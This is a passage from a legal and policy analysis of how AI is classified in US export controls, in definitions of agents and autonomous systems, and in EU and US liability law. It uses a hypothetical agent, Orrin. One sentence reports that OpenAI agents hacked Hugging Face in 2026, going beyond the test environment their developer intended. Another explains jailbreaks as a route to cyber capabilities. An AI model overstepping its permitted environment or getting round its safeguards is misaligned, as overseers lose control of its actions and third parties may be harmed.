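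A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) does count memory. BIS now considers applications to send chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within these limits. AMD's MI325X only just fits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so officials appear to have set the limits to fit products they had already chosen. The exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves.

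A laboratory can check a chip's specifications by examining the chip, because they stay the same wherever it goes, but it could not check a model's training compute by examining a copy of the model.

### The attempt to control model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has tried only once to control AI models by the computation used to train them, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule came out five days before President Biden left office and was mostly about chips. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and some low-risk transactions. Most other countries would each have had an allowance of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion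 Framework* puts at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* predicted a "compliance nightmare" because India would get the same allowance as the Solomon Islands.

The rule also created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold American safety laws use. The entry was the first US restriction of its kind, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

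*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this exemption left most open-source development outside the controls, which therefore applied only to a narrow class of models. On the day it was published, the entry may have covered no model that customers could buy, because Grok 3, the first to pass the threshold, came out a month later.

The exemption was still defensible. A licence permits sending something to a particular recipient, but a developer that publishes its weights sends them to everyone. Requiring a licence would in effect have let BIS decide whether Americans may publish a file, which raises free speech questions that selling a chip does not.

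On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule went unenforced until BIS rescinded it in November 2026 and removed entry 4E091. There is therefore no record of how a compute threshold would have worked in export control.

The entry probably would have done less than its supporters hoped. A licence requirement wouldn't stop spies from copying a model's weights, so it would mainly have affected where American companies stored and ran their own models. It would also have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, as California's threshold does.

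### Renting chips in another country

The rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule also closed a gap in the controls on remote access to computing. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over the internet. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

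Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in one of about twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order replaced "artificial intelligence", but the chips and their codes have not changed. The rule separately requires licences to send the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from this second requirement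 if the exporter files reports.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, which would take about a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. So the limit is far below what a company would need to train one of the largest models in a reasonable time. But a company renting just under the limit could match the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months without anyone needing a licence.

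The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share work and data and operate as one. A company might therefore rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected sites. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but could easily use the sites to run copies of a finished one.

A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving a Chinese company above the limit after the chips have arrived, even if all its customers were European when it bought them. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days to get a licence. Officials decide these applications case by case.

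### The exemption for recommender systems

The November rule doesn't require a licence for "commercial recommender systems", such as software that chooses which products a shopper sees or which videos come next. BIS explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat" as other advanced AI.

Suppose a video company with headquarters in Shanghai rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt, for a total of about 32 million TPP. The data centre needs a licence if the company uses the chips to train a chatbot, but not if it uses them to rank videos. Since the chips, location and customer are the same in both cases, BIS is classifying AI by use here, even though American export control is often described as control over hardware. The EU does much the same with its list of high-risk uses, but BIS's reason is national security.

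Exempting recommender systems makes sense as a way to limit the rule's burden. Ranking videos for hundreds of millions of people takes a great deal of computing power, and stopping it would do little to slow a weapons programme. But the exemption is hard to check. A data centre operator knows how many chips a customer rents and how much electricity they use, but often can't see what the customer's software does, and may have to rely mainly on the customer's word. Some recommender systems now also use language models, so an engineer and a regulator might honestly disagree about where ranking ends and general-purpose AI begins.

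BIS's reasoning is also a little uneven. The rule lists "weaponized disinformation" among the dangers of advanced AI, yet it exempts the systems that select which posts people see. The exemption is easier to defend if BIS is mainly worried about chips being used to build new capabilities. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess how their recommender systems contribute to risks such as harm to elections. Recommender systems are thus a low risk under US chip controls and a significant one under EU platform rules, and these classifications could both be right because the regulators have different concerns.

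### Access to a hosted model

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models by name. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

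The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Naming two products makes clear which models are covered, but other developers can't tell whether their next model will need a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that the letter relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a small group of countries, yet applied to foreign nationals from every country.

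A harder legal problem is whether a person who sends a prompt and reads the reply has received an export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export", but only if the exporter releases the technology or its source code, and someone who chats with Fable never sees its weights. The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because BIS's deemed-export rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

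*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for controlling the weights but a weaker one for treating every conversation with the model as an export, and the letter depended on both.

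One company sued on 23 June, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, before a court could settle the dispute, in a letter reported in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not apply that criterion to its own model.

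### Once the weights are public

BIS's regulations generally don't apply to published software. Khawam argues that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is computing power. Anyone can download the weights, but running a large model for millions of users, or training it much further, still takes a lot of chips. The November rule applies to computing power in the same way whether the model is open or closed.

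Restricting computing power is a poor way to control small groups, however. One server with eight H100s can run a compressed copy of Llama 3.1 405B, and the server's TPP is about 126,000, roughly a hundredth of the November limit. The restrictions might affect a military that wants to give every unit an assistant, but they would not hinder five people who want help with a pathogen.

Companies that host models are another possible chokepoint. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse, and that policymakers should abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims. A host can identify customers, watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. But these measures cover only people who use its service, and people planning misuse have the most reason to run the model themselves.

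The government could also require developers to get a licence before releasing a model's weights. An article in Just Security opposes this for open models because developers would have to check who their users were, which would end the open access that defines such models. It adds that the controls would do little about domestic misuse, and recommends judging each model separately. That would at least avoid restricting harmless models, but someone would have to assess each model before its release.

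None of this gives the US much control over models that foreign companies publish. In 2026 the debate in Washington turned to whether to penalise American companies for hosting Chinese open-weight models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. Such a rule would regulate what comes into the country, so it would need another category, based on where a model came from.

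### Could a safety category do the same job?

The AI Diffusion Rule used the same compute threshold as California, but a single list of dangerous models would not serve both export control and California's law well, because each category would miss cases that matter for the other purpose.

Suppose a company trains a small model to find armoured vehicles in satellite pictures. Training might take 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold, and the model isn't a foundation model because it can do only one thing. No frontier safety law would apply to it, which seems right, because it won't help anyone make a pathogen and won't escape its developer's control. But an export officer would care a great deal about who was buying it. In January 2020, BIS placed a temporary control on roughly this kind of software, used to train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite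 and aerial images, and required a licence for every destination except Canada.

An export category can miss models that need safety testing. Suppose an American developer trains a model with 2×10^26 operations, finds that it gives expert help with biological weapons, and publishes the weights. California's law treats it as a frontier model. The AI Diffusion Rule would have exempted it because the weights were public, although publication makes this danger worse. If the developer kept the weights and sold access only to Americans, there would be no export to review, but a customer could still misuse the model.

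The Fable order is a real example of this problem if, as Loveless suggests, officials were worried that a jailbreak (a way of bypassing a model's safeguards) could give foreigners powerful cyber capabilities, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American. The order required Anthropic to exclude a Canadian researcher on its own staff but would have let an American criminal keep an account. It protected against domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign and so shut everyone out.

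The two kinds of official could still use the same measurements. A licensing officer would want to know if a safety test shows that a model can break into well-defended networks. But the officer would still have to consider who would receive the model, which the test can't measure.

### Orrin at the border

Suppose Pellworth runs Orrin on rented servers in the United States and customers use it over the internet. The original model's weights are public, so BIS's regulations generally don't apply to them. Pellworth's retrained weights are not public, and training them took 1.05×10^26 operations in total. The AI Diffusion Rule might have covered them, depending on how BIS treated a closed model built on an open one. Now that entry 4E091 is gone, they probably belong in the residual class, EAR99.

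Pellworth can therefore copy the weights to a server in Frankfurt without a licence, and a German customer can use Orrin from Berlin. On BIS's traditional view, that customer receives no export because they can't download the software. Pellworth still has to screen out people and companies on the restricted lists, and it could need a licence if it knew someone wanted the weights for a missile programme.

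The November rule is unlikely to affect Pellworth, because the company would have to devote the computing power of 760 H100s to Chinese-headquartered customers or others on the list. Renting that many chips for a year costs about $13 million, a third of Pellworth's revenue. If Pellworth did reach that scale, the data centre would have to work out whether selling an agent's services counts as providing "indirect access" to the chips. The rule's wording is broad enough that a careful operator would ask BIS first.

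Pellworth's model counts as a frontier model in California but has no entry on the export control list. A single sale to a buyer on a restricted list could still change its export status, even if Pellworth didn't change the model.

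## Defining agents and autonomous systems

Whether Orrin checks with a customer before paying for a hotel doesn't affect its classification under California's safety law or the US export rules. Other laws do distinguish between the two cases, usually with the word "autonomous" or "agent". The scope of "autonomous" is indefinite until a law states which function the machine performs and which person is not involved. A dishwasher, for example, washes plates autonomously but needs someone to load them.

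### Contracts, weapons and cars

| Definition | Function | Which human is absent | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Electronic agent" in the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act | Starting an action, or responding to an electronic message or performance | Anyone who would review it or take part | Whether a contract can exist when no person looked at it |
| "Autonomous weapon system" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 | Selecting and engaging targets | An operator who intervenes after activation | Whether the weapon needs an extra review |
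| Driving automation levels | Steering, controlling speed and watching the road | At Level 3, a driver who watches the road; at Levels 4 and 5, also one who stands ready to take over | How engineers and regulators describe a driving feature |
| Self-driving test in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Controlling the vehicle's motion safely and legally | Anyone who controls the vehicle or watches in order to intervene at once | Whether the government may authorise the car to drive itself |

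The definition of an electronic agent comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model text from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Nearly every American state has enacted it. Under the act, programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. If an online bookshop's website confirms an order overnight, the shop has sold the book even though no employee saw the order. The commissioners' comment explains that the necessary intention comes from the way people program and use the machine.

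The commissioners considered such a website an automatic tool. They reserved the word "autonomously" for programs that might one day learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and suggested that courts could read the definition of "electronic agent" to include them. By their usage, the bookshop's website is an electronic agent but isn't autonomous, even though it works without a human.

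The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the definition depends mainly on the operator's role and not on how sophisticated the technology is. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out, the usual definition therefore covers some mundane, decades-old equipment. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which shoots down incoming missiles, has been in service since 1980.

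This breadth does little harm because the directive doesn't ban anything. According to Lawfare, it only identifies the systems that need extra review before development, though it is widely mistaken for a ban. The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", but it still defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* also excludes mines, unarmed drones and systems for cyberspace operations. Without the exclusion, a landmine might count as autonomous because nobody operates it when it detonates.

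Other governments have used "autonomous" much more narrowly. In 2011 the UK's defence ministry described an autonomous system as one that can understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* objects that this seems to require something close to general AI, which armed forces are very unlikely to want in a weapon. A government using that definition could truthfully deny having any autonomous weapons even if its ships carried a Phalanx.

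The same confusion came up in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, said Anthropic's position was reasonable. But he called its phrase "fully autonomous weapons" unhelpful because nobody knows what it means. The phrase has at least one official meaning, since the Congressional Research Service treats "full autonomy" as another name for the directive's concept, but a listener could not know that Anthropic intended that meaning.

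The engineering body SAE International sorts cars' driving features into six levels, from 0 to 5. A Level 2 feature steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away but has to take over when the car signals. A Level 4 feature needs nobody to take over within set conditions, such as one city in good weather, and a Level 5 feature could drive anywhere. A feature's level depends on what the manufacturer designed it to do, not on how well it does it.

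The UK's self-driving test depends partly on how well a car drives. A car travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the car or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To pass the test, it must be able to travel this way safely and legally. Once the government has authorised the car, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives itself.

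### What goes wrong when laws swap definitions

A weapon that a person supervises can count as autonomous under American rules, but a car under similar supervision does not count as autonomous under British ones. The Pentagon's definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to fire. Both rules make sense. A sailor watching a gun may have only a few seconds to stop it, so officials have good reason to examine the design beforehand. A driver who has to keep watching the road should stay responsible for the driving.

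If the Pentagon adopted the British approach to supervision, the Navy could avoid a review by assigning a sailor to watch the screen. A Level 2 car could count as self-driving in Britain under the Pentagon's approach, and its driver might escape prosecution for failing to watch the road.

Adding the UK Act's requirement to act safely and legally to the other definitions would be even worse. If it were part of the definition of an electronic agent, a shop whose faulty website broke consumer law could argue that the website wasn't an electronic agent and that the shop had made no contracts. In the weapons directive, it would exempt the least reliable weapons from review. But the UK Act needs the requirement, because otherwise a car designed for Level 4 that regularly ran red lights could qualify as self-driving.

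The definition of an electronic agent would be far too broad for cars. It covers programs that act without review "in whole or in part", so ordinary cruise control might meet it. The Pentagon's emphasis on selection would be too narrow for contracts because it would exclude a bookshop's website, where the customer chooses the book.

A definition based on function can also go out of date when engineers move the function to another part of the system. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the category should include both drones and the software that directs them. This follows naturally from the existing test. If a command program picks the target and the drone just flies to it, officials who examine only the drone will miss the target selection.

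But CSIS also says its definition would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That could include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries and doesn't select or engage targets. A sentence stating that a weapon system includes the software that selects its targets would solve the problem with less disruption. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also favours an update.

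### One agent, two regulated objects

The EU AI Act doesn't define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say this was deliberate: the Act regulates AI systems regardless of architecture so that legislators don't have to rewrite the definition whenever methods change. They find that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission also considers the existing categories sufficient, but describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

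When a company builds an agent on someone else's general-purpose model, EU law regulates the model and the resulting system separately, with a set of duties for each. In Orrin's case, the original developer is responsible for the model and Pellworth for the system.

Autonomy affects these two classifications differently. According to the Commission, a model's level of autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated a systemic risk. Whether the agent is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. It is a little odd that tool use counts toward the model's classification, because Pellworth gave Orrin access to customers' accounts, and the developer of the original model may know nothing about it.

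In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should move towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates an agent's work across models and tools. There is a good case for this, since a model's developer can't foresee every set of tools it will be used with. But some safeguards work better in the model. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) give the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, which its developer can do more reliably than dozens of companies that build on it.

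The uses that Nannini and colleagues compare show how much an agent's classification under the AI Act depends on its purpose. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates and drafts rejection emails is high-risk. A coding agent that writes, tests and deploys software is mainly subject to transparency duties, though it might have much more freedom and could wipe a company's database. A finance agent that pays invoices becomes high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness. These classifications are defensible in a law much concerned with fundamental rights, but they make "high-risk" a poor guide to how much an agent can do alone.

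### Who decides an agent's purpose

A general-purpose agent has no obvious single purpose, and Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk class just by saying its product is meant for other uses. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 suggest it could not. Under the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials indicate that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

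Orrin would therefore be high-risk by default. Pellworth could avoid this classification by consistently excluding uses such as recruitment and credit assessment, but not if its user guide also explained how to sort job applications. This is stricter than Colorado's rule for chatbots, which leaves more to the vendor's own terms. It is also more sensible, because it makes it harder for a vendor to profit from a use that its terms forbid. The EU has delayed the high-risk obligations until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so Pellworth has some time to prepare.

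The 2026 amendments make the exclusion more valuable to Pellworth. A customer who repurposes an AI system for a high-risk use becomes its provider, and the original provider normally has to supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the original provider doesn't have these duties if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. A shop owner who ignored Pellworth's exclusion and used Orrin to sort job applications could take on a provider's duties without a right to the information needed to carry them out.

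### A survey of agent definitions

Regulators and governments have published their own descriptions of agents, mostly in guidance. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare eleven texts with documentation from six developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They conclude that the texts describe how agents appear to behave but not how they work. They describe an agent as a model inside a loop, in which a program runs the model, carries out the action specified in its output, feeds the result back and repeats until the task is finished.

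The sample is weaker evidence about legal definitions than it first seems, because only one of the eleven texts, the EU AI Act, is binding legislation. The others include an academic working paper on AI that obeys treaties and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. Four of the eleven define AI in general but not agents: the AI Act, the principles of the G7 and OECD, the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a Singaporean framework from 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The other seven are the working paper, the bank's press release, and texts from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the European Commission, the UK's data protection regulator, and the governments of New Zealand and New South Wales.

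Osmond and Jego point out that two of the European texts, one by the Data Protection Supervisor and the other a Commission report, reserve the term "agentic AI" for several agents working together. But a single model in a loop that can write to a live database may do more damage than a group of models that only exchange messages. A law that copied the texts' definition would not cover the single model. The definition has done little harm so far, because neither text imposes duties.

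They also object to claims that agents learn and remember. Developers usually freeze a model's parameters before releasing it, and what people call an agent's memory is stored text that software adds to later prompts. This is a fair description of the model, but they go too far in concluding that the system hasn't changed at all. If Orrin stores a note that a customer always accepts the most expensive room, it may book differently next month even though its parameters are the same. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour has drifted.

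Osmond and Jego also object to words such as "reason", "decide" and "judgment", which they think direct regulators towards an imaginary mind. They would prefer regulators to examine permissions, access controls and the developer's instructions. This advice is useful because an inspector can check all of these, but following it doesn't require new vocabulary. A law can mention a program's "decisions" and still limit what the program may do with a bank account.

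Their technical argument is also inconsistent about instructions. They write that an agent's instructions, tool permissions and surrounding software strictly limit its behaviour. But when they discuss the proposal for treaty-following AI, they object that prompting a model to check its own actions isn't a structural constraint. The objection is right, since models don't always follow instructions, but it undermines their claim that instructions strictly limit behaviour.

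The AI Act is also clearer than they suggest about a company that takes an open-weight model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a customer database. They say the Act has no clear framework for this case, but Nannini and colleagues' division between model and system shows that the company is normally the provider of a new AI system. The Act's duties for providers may be badly designed for agents, but it is reasonably clear who has them.

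Osmond and Jego's proposed definition has several of the faults they criticise. They define an agentic system as one that "pursues defined goals by autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions" with minimal human intervention. The definition uses human vocabulary, makes human involvement a matter of degree and omits the loop. It also describes the system as operating "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". If a statute used that phrase, an agent that breached its guardrails might no longer count as an agent, which is the same mistake as exempting unreliable weapons from review.

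### Levels of autonomy

Osmond and Jego's remaining objection is that autonomy doesn't come in levels. They argue that putting a model in a loop with tools changes its structure, so a chatbot and an agent don't belong on one scale. This is partly right, because a program that can only write text can't empty a bank account, however little anyone supervises it. But agents with the same loop can still differ in autonomy, since one might need approval for every payment and another for none. Osmond and Jego themselves describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step, and a developer can remove some of those steps and keep others. They also use levels themselves when they warn that regulators are leaving a gap for "Level 3" agents.

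Gardhouse and colleagues cite a scale by Kevin Feng and colleagues (2025) that sorts AI agents into five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user operates the agent directly. At the next three, the user is a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, and at the highest, the user only observes. The scale would help a buyer understand how much attention an agent needs, and a regulator could require better logs or more testing as human involvement falls.

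An autonomy level is harder to assign to an agent than to a driving feature, which has one main function. An agent such as Orrin might read email freely, ask before spending more than $100 and never delete files without permission, and a customer could change all three settings in a minute. A regulator would have to assign a level to each function and setting. Approval can also become a formality. Someone who clicks "yes" on fifty bookings in a row still technically approves each one, so the law would need something like California's test for genuine human review.

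Autonomy levels also do not measure competence. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, where it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, with improved models and oversight tools, the system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. An agent that ran the machine at a profit under the same supervision would be at the same level.

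Even the name of the top level can cause confusion. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 calls a system autonomous only if it can change its goals or its intended domain of use without outside control. Nannini and colleagues dismiss this as science fiction and use "full autonomy" for the standard's next level down, full automation. Their dismissal may be too confident, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 went well beyond the test environment their developer intended. A statute that used the term "fully autonomous" and cited the standard without specifying a level could cover many products or almost none.

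A yes-or-no category works better when the legal result is also yes or no. A court has to decide whether a contract exists, and a driver needs to know whether it is legal to stop watching the road. Knowing that the car is at Level 3 isn't enough unless the law clearly says whether drivers may do so at that level. Levels are more useful for duties that can increase gradually, such as testing and record-keeping. The drawback of a single cutoff is that developers will design products to fall just on one side of it, for instance by adding one approval at the end of a long task.

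### Whether "agent" should be a new legal category

The argument for a new category is that rules written for ordinary AI may miss what agents do between receiving a request and producing a result. Nannini and colleagues quote a warning from the think tank The Future Society that the EU's technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". They add that by early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or their use of tools. A new category would at least require someone to write that guidance.

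There is no stable definition of an AI agent on which to base a separate legal category. The Commission says that people use the term inconsistently, and official texts differ on whether a single agent is enough to meet the definition. Most American states already have the term "electronic agent" in their statutes, where it covers a simple shopping website. If they added a chapter on "AI agents", courts would have to work out how the two terms relate. Many agents also already fall under rules for their use, such as recruitment or lending, so a separate category could impose two sets of duties for the same risk.

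Legislators could probably get most of the benefit by regulating particular powers. For example, a law could require a spending limit and a log for any AI system that can make payments without a person approving each one. An inspector could check whether the law applies by looking at the system's permissions, and nobody would have to decide whether the system plans, reasons or is truly an agent. Such a law would miss agents that do harm in other ways, so legislators would need to extend it to other powers as problems appeared.

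### Orrin as an electronic agent and as a weapon

The Utah Code's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* follows the model text on automated transactions. If a customer in Utah tells Orrin to find a room in Denver, and Orrin books one without showing it to the customer first, Orrin is an electronic agent. If Orrin waits for the customer to check and approve the room, it probably isn't one for that booking, although the hotel's website may be. The contract can be valid either way. The approval step wouldn't by itself change whether Orrin is high-risk in the EU, because its intended purpose would be the same.

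Orrin, which books hotels and writes code, is not an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's directive. The directive still wouldn't apply if a US military unit used Orrin to find and break into an enemy's computers, with nobody approving each target. Orrin would then be choosing and attacking targets without further intervention, but the directive excludes autonomous systems for cyberspace operations. If Orrin also rented the servers for the attack without anyone reviewing the order, it would be an electronic agent for that purchase.

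## Classifying AI for liability

If Orrin books the wrong hotel, a court may have to decide whether the customer, the hotel, the original model's developer or Pellworth bears the cost. To do that, it needs to know who made, sold, changed, controlled or used the product.

Apart from contract claims, lawyers mostly rely on three kinds of liability. Under negligence law, people pay for harm they would have avoided by taking reasonable care. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm its defective products cause, even if it took reasonable care. Under vicarious liability, one party, usually an employer, pays for a wrong someone else commits while working for it.

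In a negligence case, the court would consider what Pellworth knew about Orrin's mistakes, how it tested for them and what a careful competitor would have done. In a product liability case, it would have to decide whether Orrin is a product, who manufactured it and whether it was less safe than people could expect. Vicarious liability suits AI poorly because it normally requires a wrong by a person. It could make Pellworth liable for an engineer's carelessness, but Orrin isn't an employee, and whether an AI could have duties of its own is a question of legal status. The court wouldn't need to know Orrin's training compute in any of these cases.

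### Software as a product in the EU

The EU's new rules on strict product liability apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. They replace a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) includes software in its definition of "product", whether customers install it or use it over the internet. Orrin is therefore a product even though Pellworth runs it on rented servers.

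The directive's recitals say that the provider of an AI system, as the AI Act defines one, counts as a manufacturer. Borrowing the definition does no harm here because a company that produces software is a manufacturer whether or not the software meets that definition. This includes a company whose rule-based program falls outside the AI Act.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account any ability to keep learning after its sale. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. The defence may help AI developers more than it helps most manufacturers, since researchers keep finding new ways for models to fail.

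Claimants must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, which could be hopeless for someone who has only seen Orrin's replies. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and it must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of this complexity, but they also mention innovative medical devices. A claimant can use this rule without proving that the product was AI.

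Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and "pure economic loss", meaning a loss of money that doesn't result from one of the other kinds of damage. People can still claim for such losses under national law, for example for breach of contract.

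### Modified products and free software

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its original risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Removing a model's safety training could easily qualify, even though the Commission's one-third rule doesn't cover it.

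Someone who modifies a product can avoid liability by proving that the defect is in a part the modification didn't affect. A garage that replaced a car's brakes can easily prove this if the engine later catches fire. But further training of an AI model usually adjusts numbers throughout the model, so there may be no unaffected part. A court might reasonably accept different evidence, such as a test showing that the original model makes the same mistake.

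The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product, the company is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. This rule is sensible for a programmer's hobby project but harder to apply to an open-weight model from a large company, which may give the model away to attract customers to a paid service.

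The AI Act's open-source exemptions usually end when a model's training takes more than 10^25 operations. Under the liability directive, by contrast, a university could give away a model of any size without becoming liable for its defects, while a company that sold even a tiny model would be liable.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. The proposal covered claims based on fault, such as negligence, and could have helped people with losses that the product rules leave out. It took its definitions of "AI system", "high-risk AI system" and "provider" from the AI Act.

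Under the proposal, courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about an AI system suspected of causing damage only if the system was high-risk. The proposal would also have helped victims prove that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. To get this help against the provider of a high-risk system, victims would have had to show that the provider had breached particular duties in the AI Act. For other AI systems, the court would first have had to find that this causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

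Suppose Orrin sends a customer's money to the wrong person. The customer's right to see Pellworth's records would have depended on whether Orrin was classified as high-risk. That classification depends largely on which uses Pellworth excludes, so the customer's right would have depended on what the user guide said about job applications.

There was a case for borrowing the AI Act's definitions, because providers of high-risk systems have to keep logs and documentation that a court could have ordered them to disclose. But the Act's problems would have come with its definitions. A victim might have had to show that a system "infers" before getting any help, and until the delayed high-risk obligations took effect, claimants would have had no breach of them to prove.

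The withdrawal still left a gap. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed this gap and the case for a new European proposal with Jahangir (2026) in October 2026. A new directive could reuse the complexity test from the product rules to cover fault-based claims without the AI Act's categories.

### Garcia and the line between product and service

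American product liability is mostly state law, and judges disagree about whether software is a product. The standard examples of products are objects such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally don't treat words, images or ideas as products. For that reason, a court rejected a mother's product liability claim against the maker of a video game that she alleged had inspired a player to stab her son.

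The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of heavily using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

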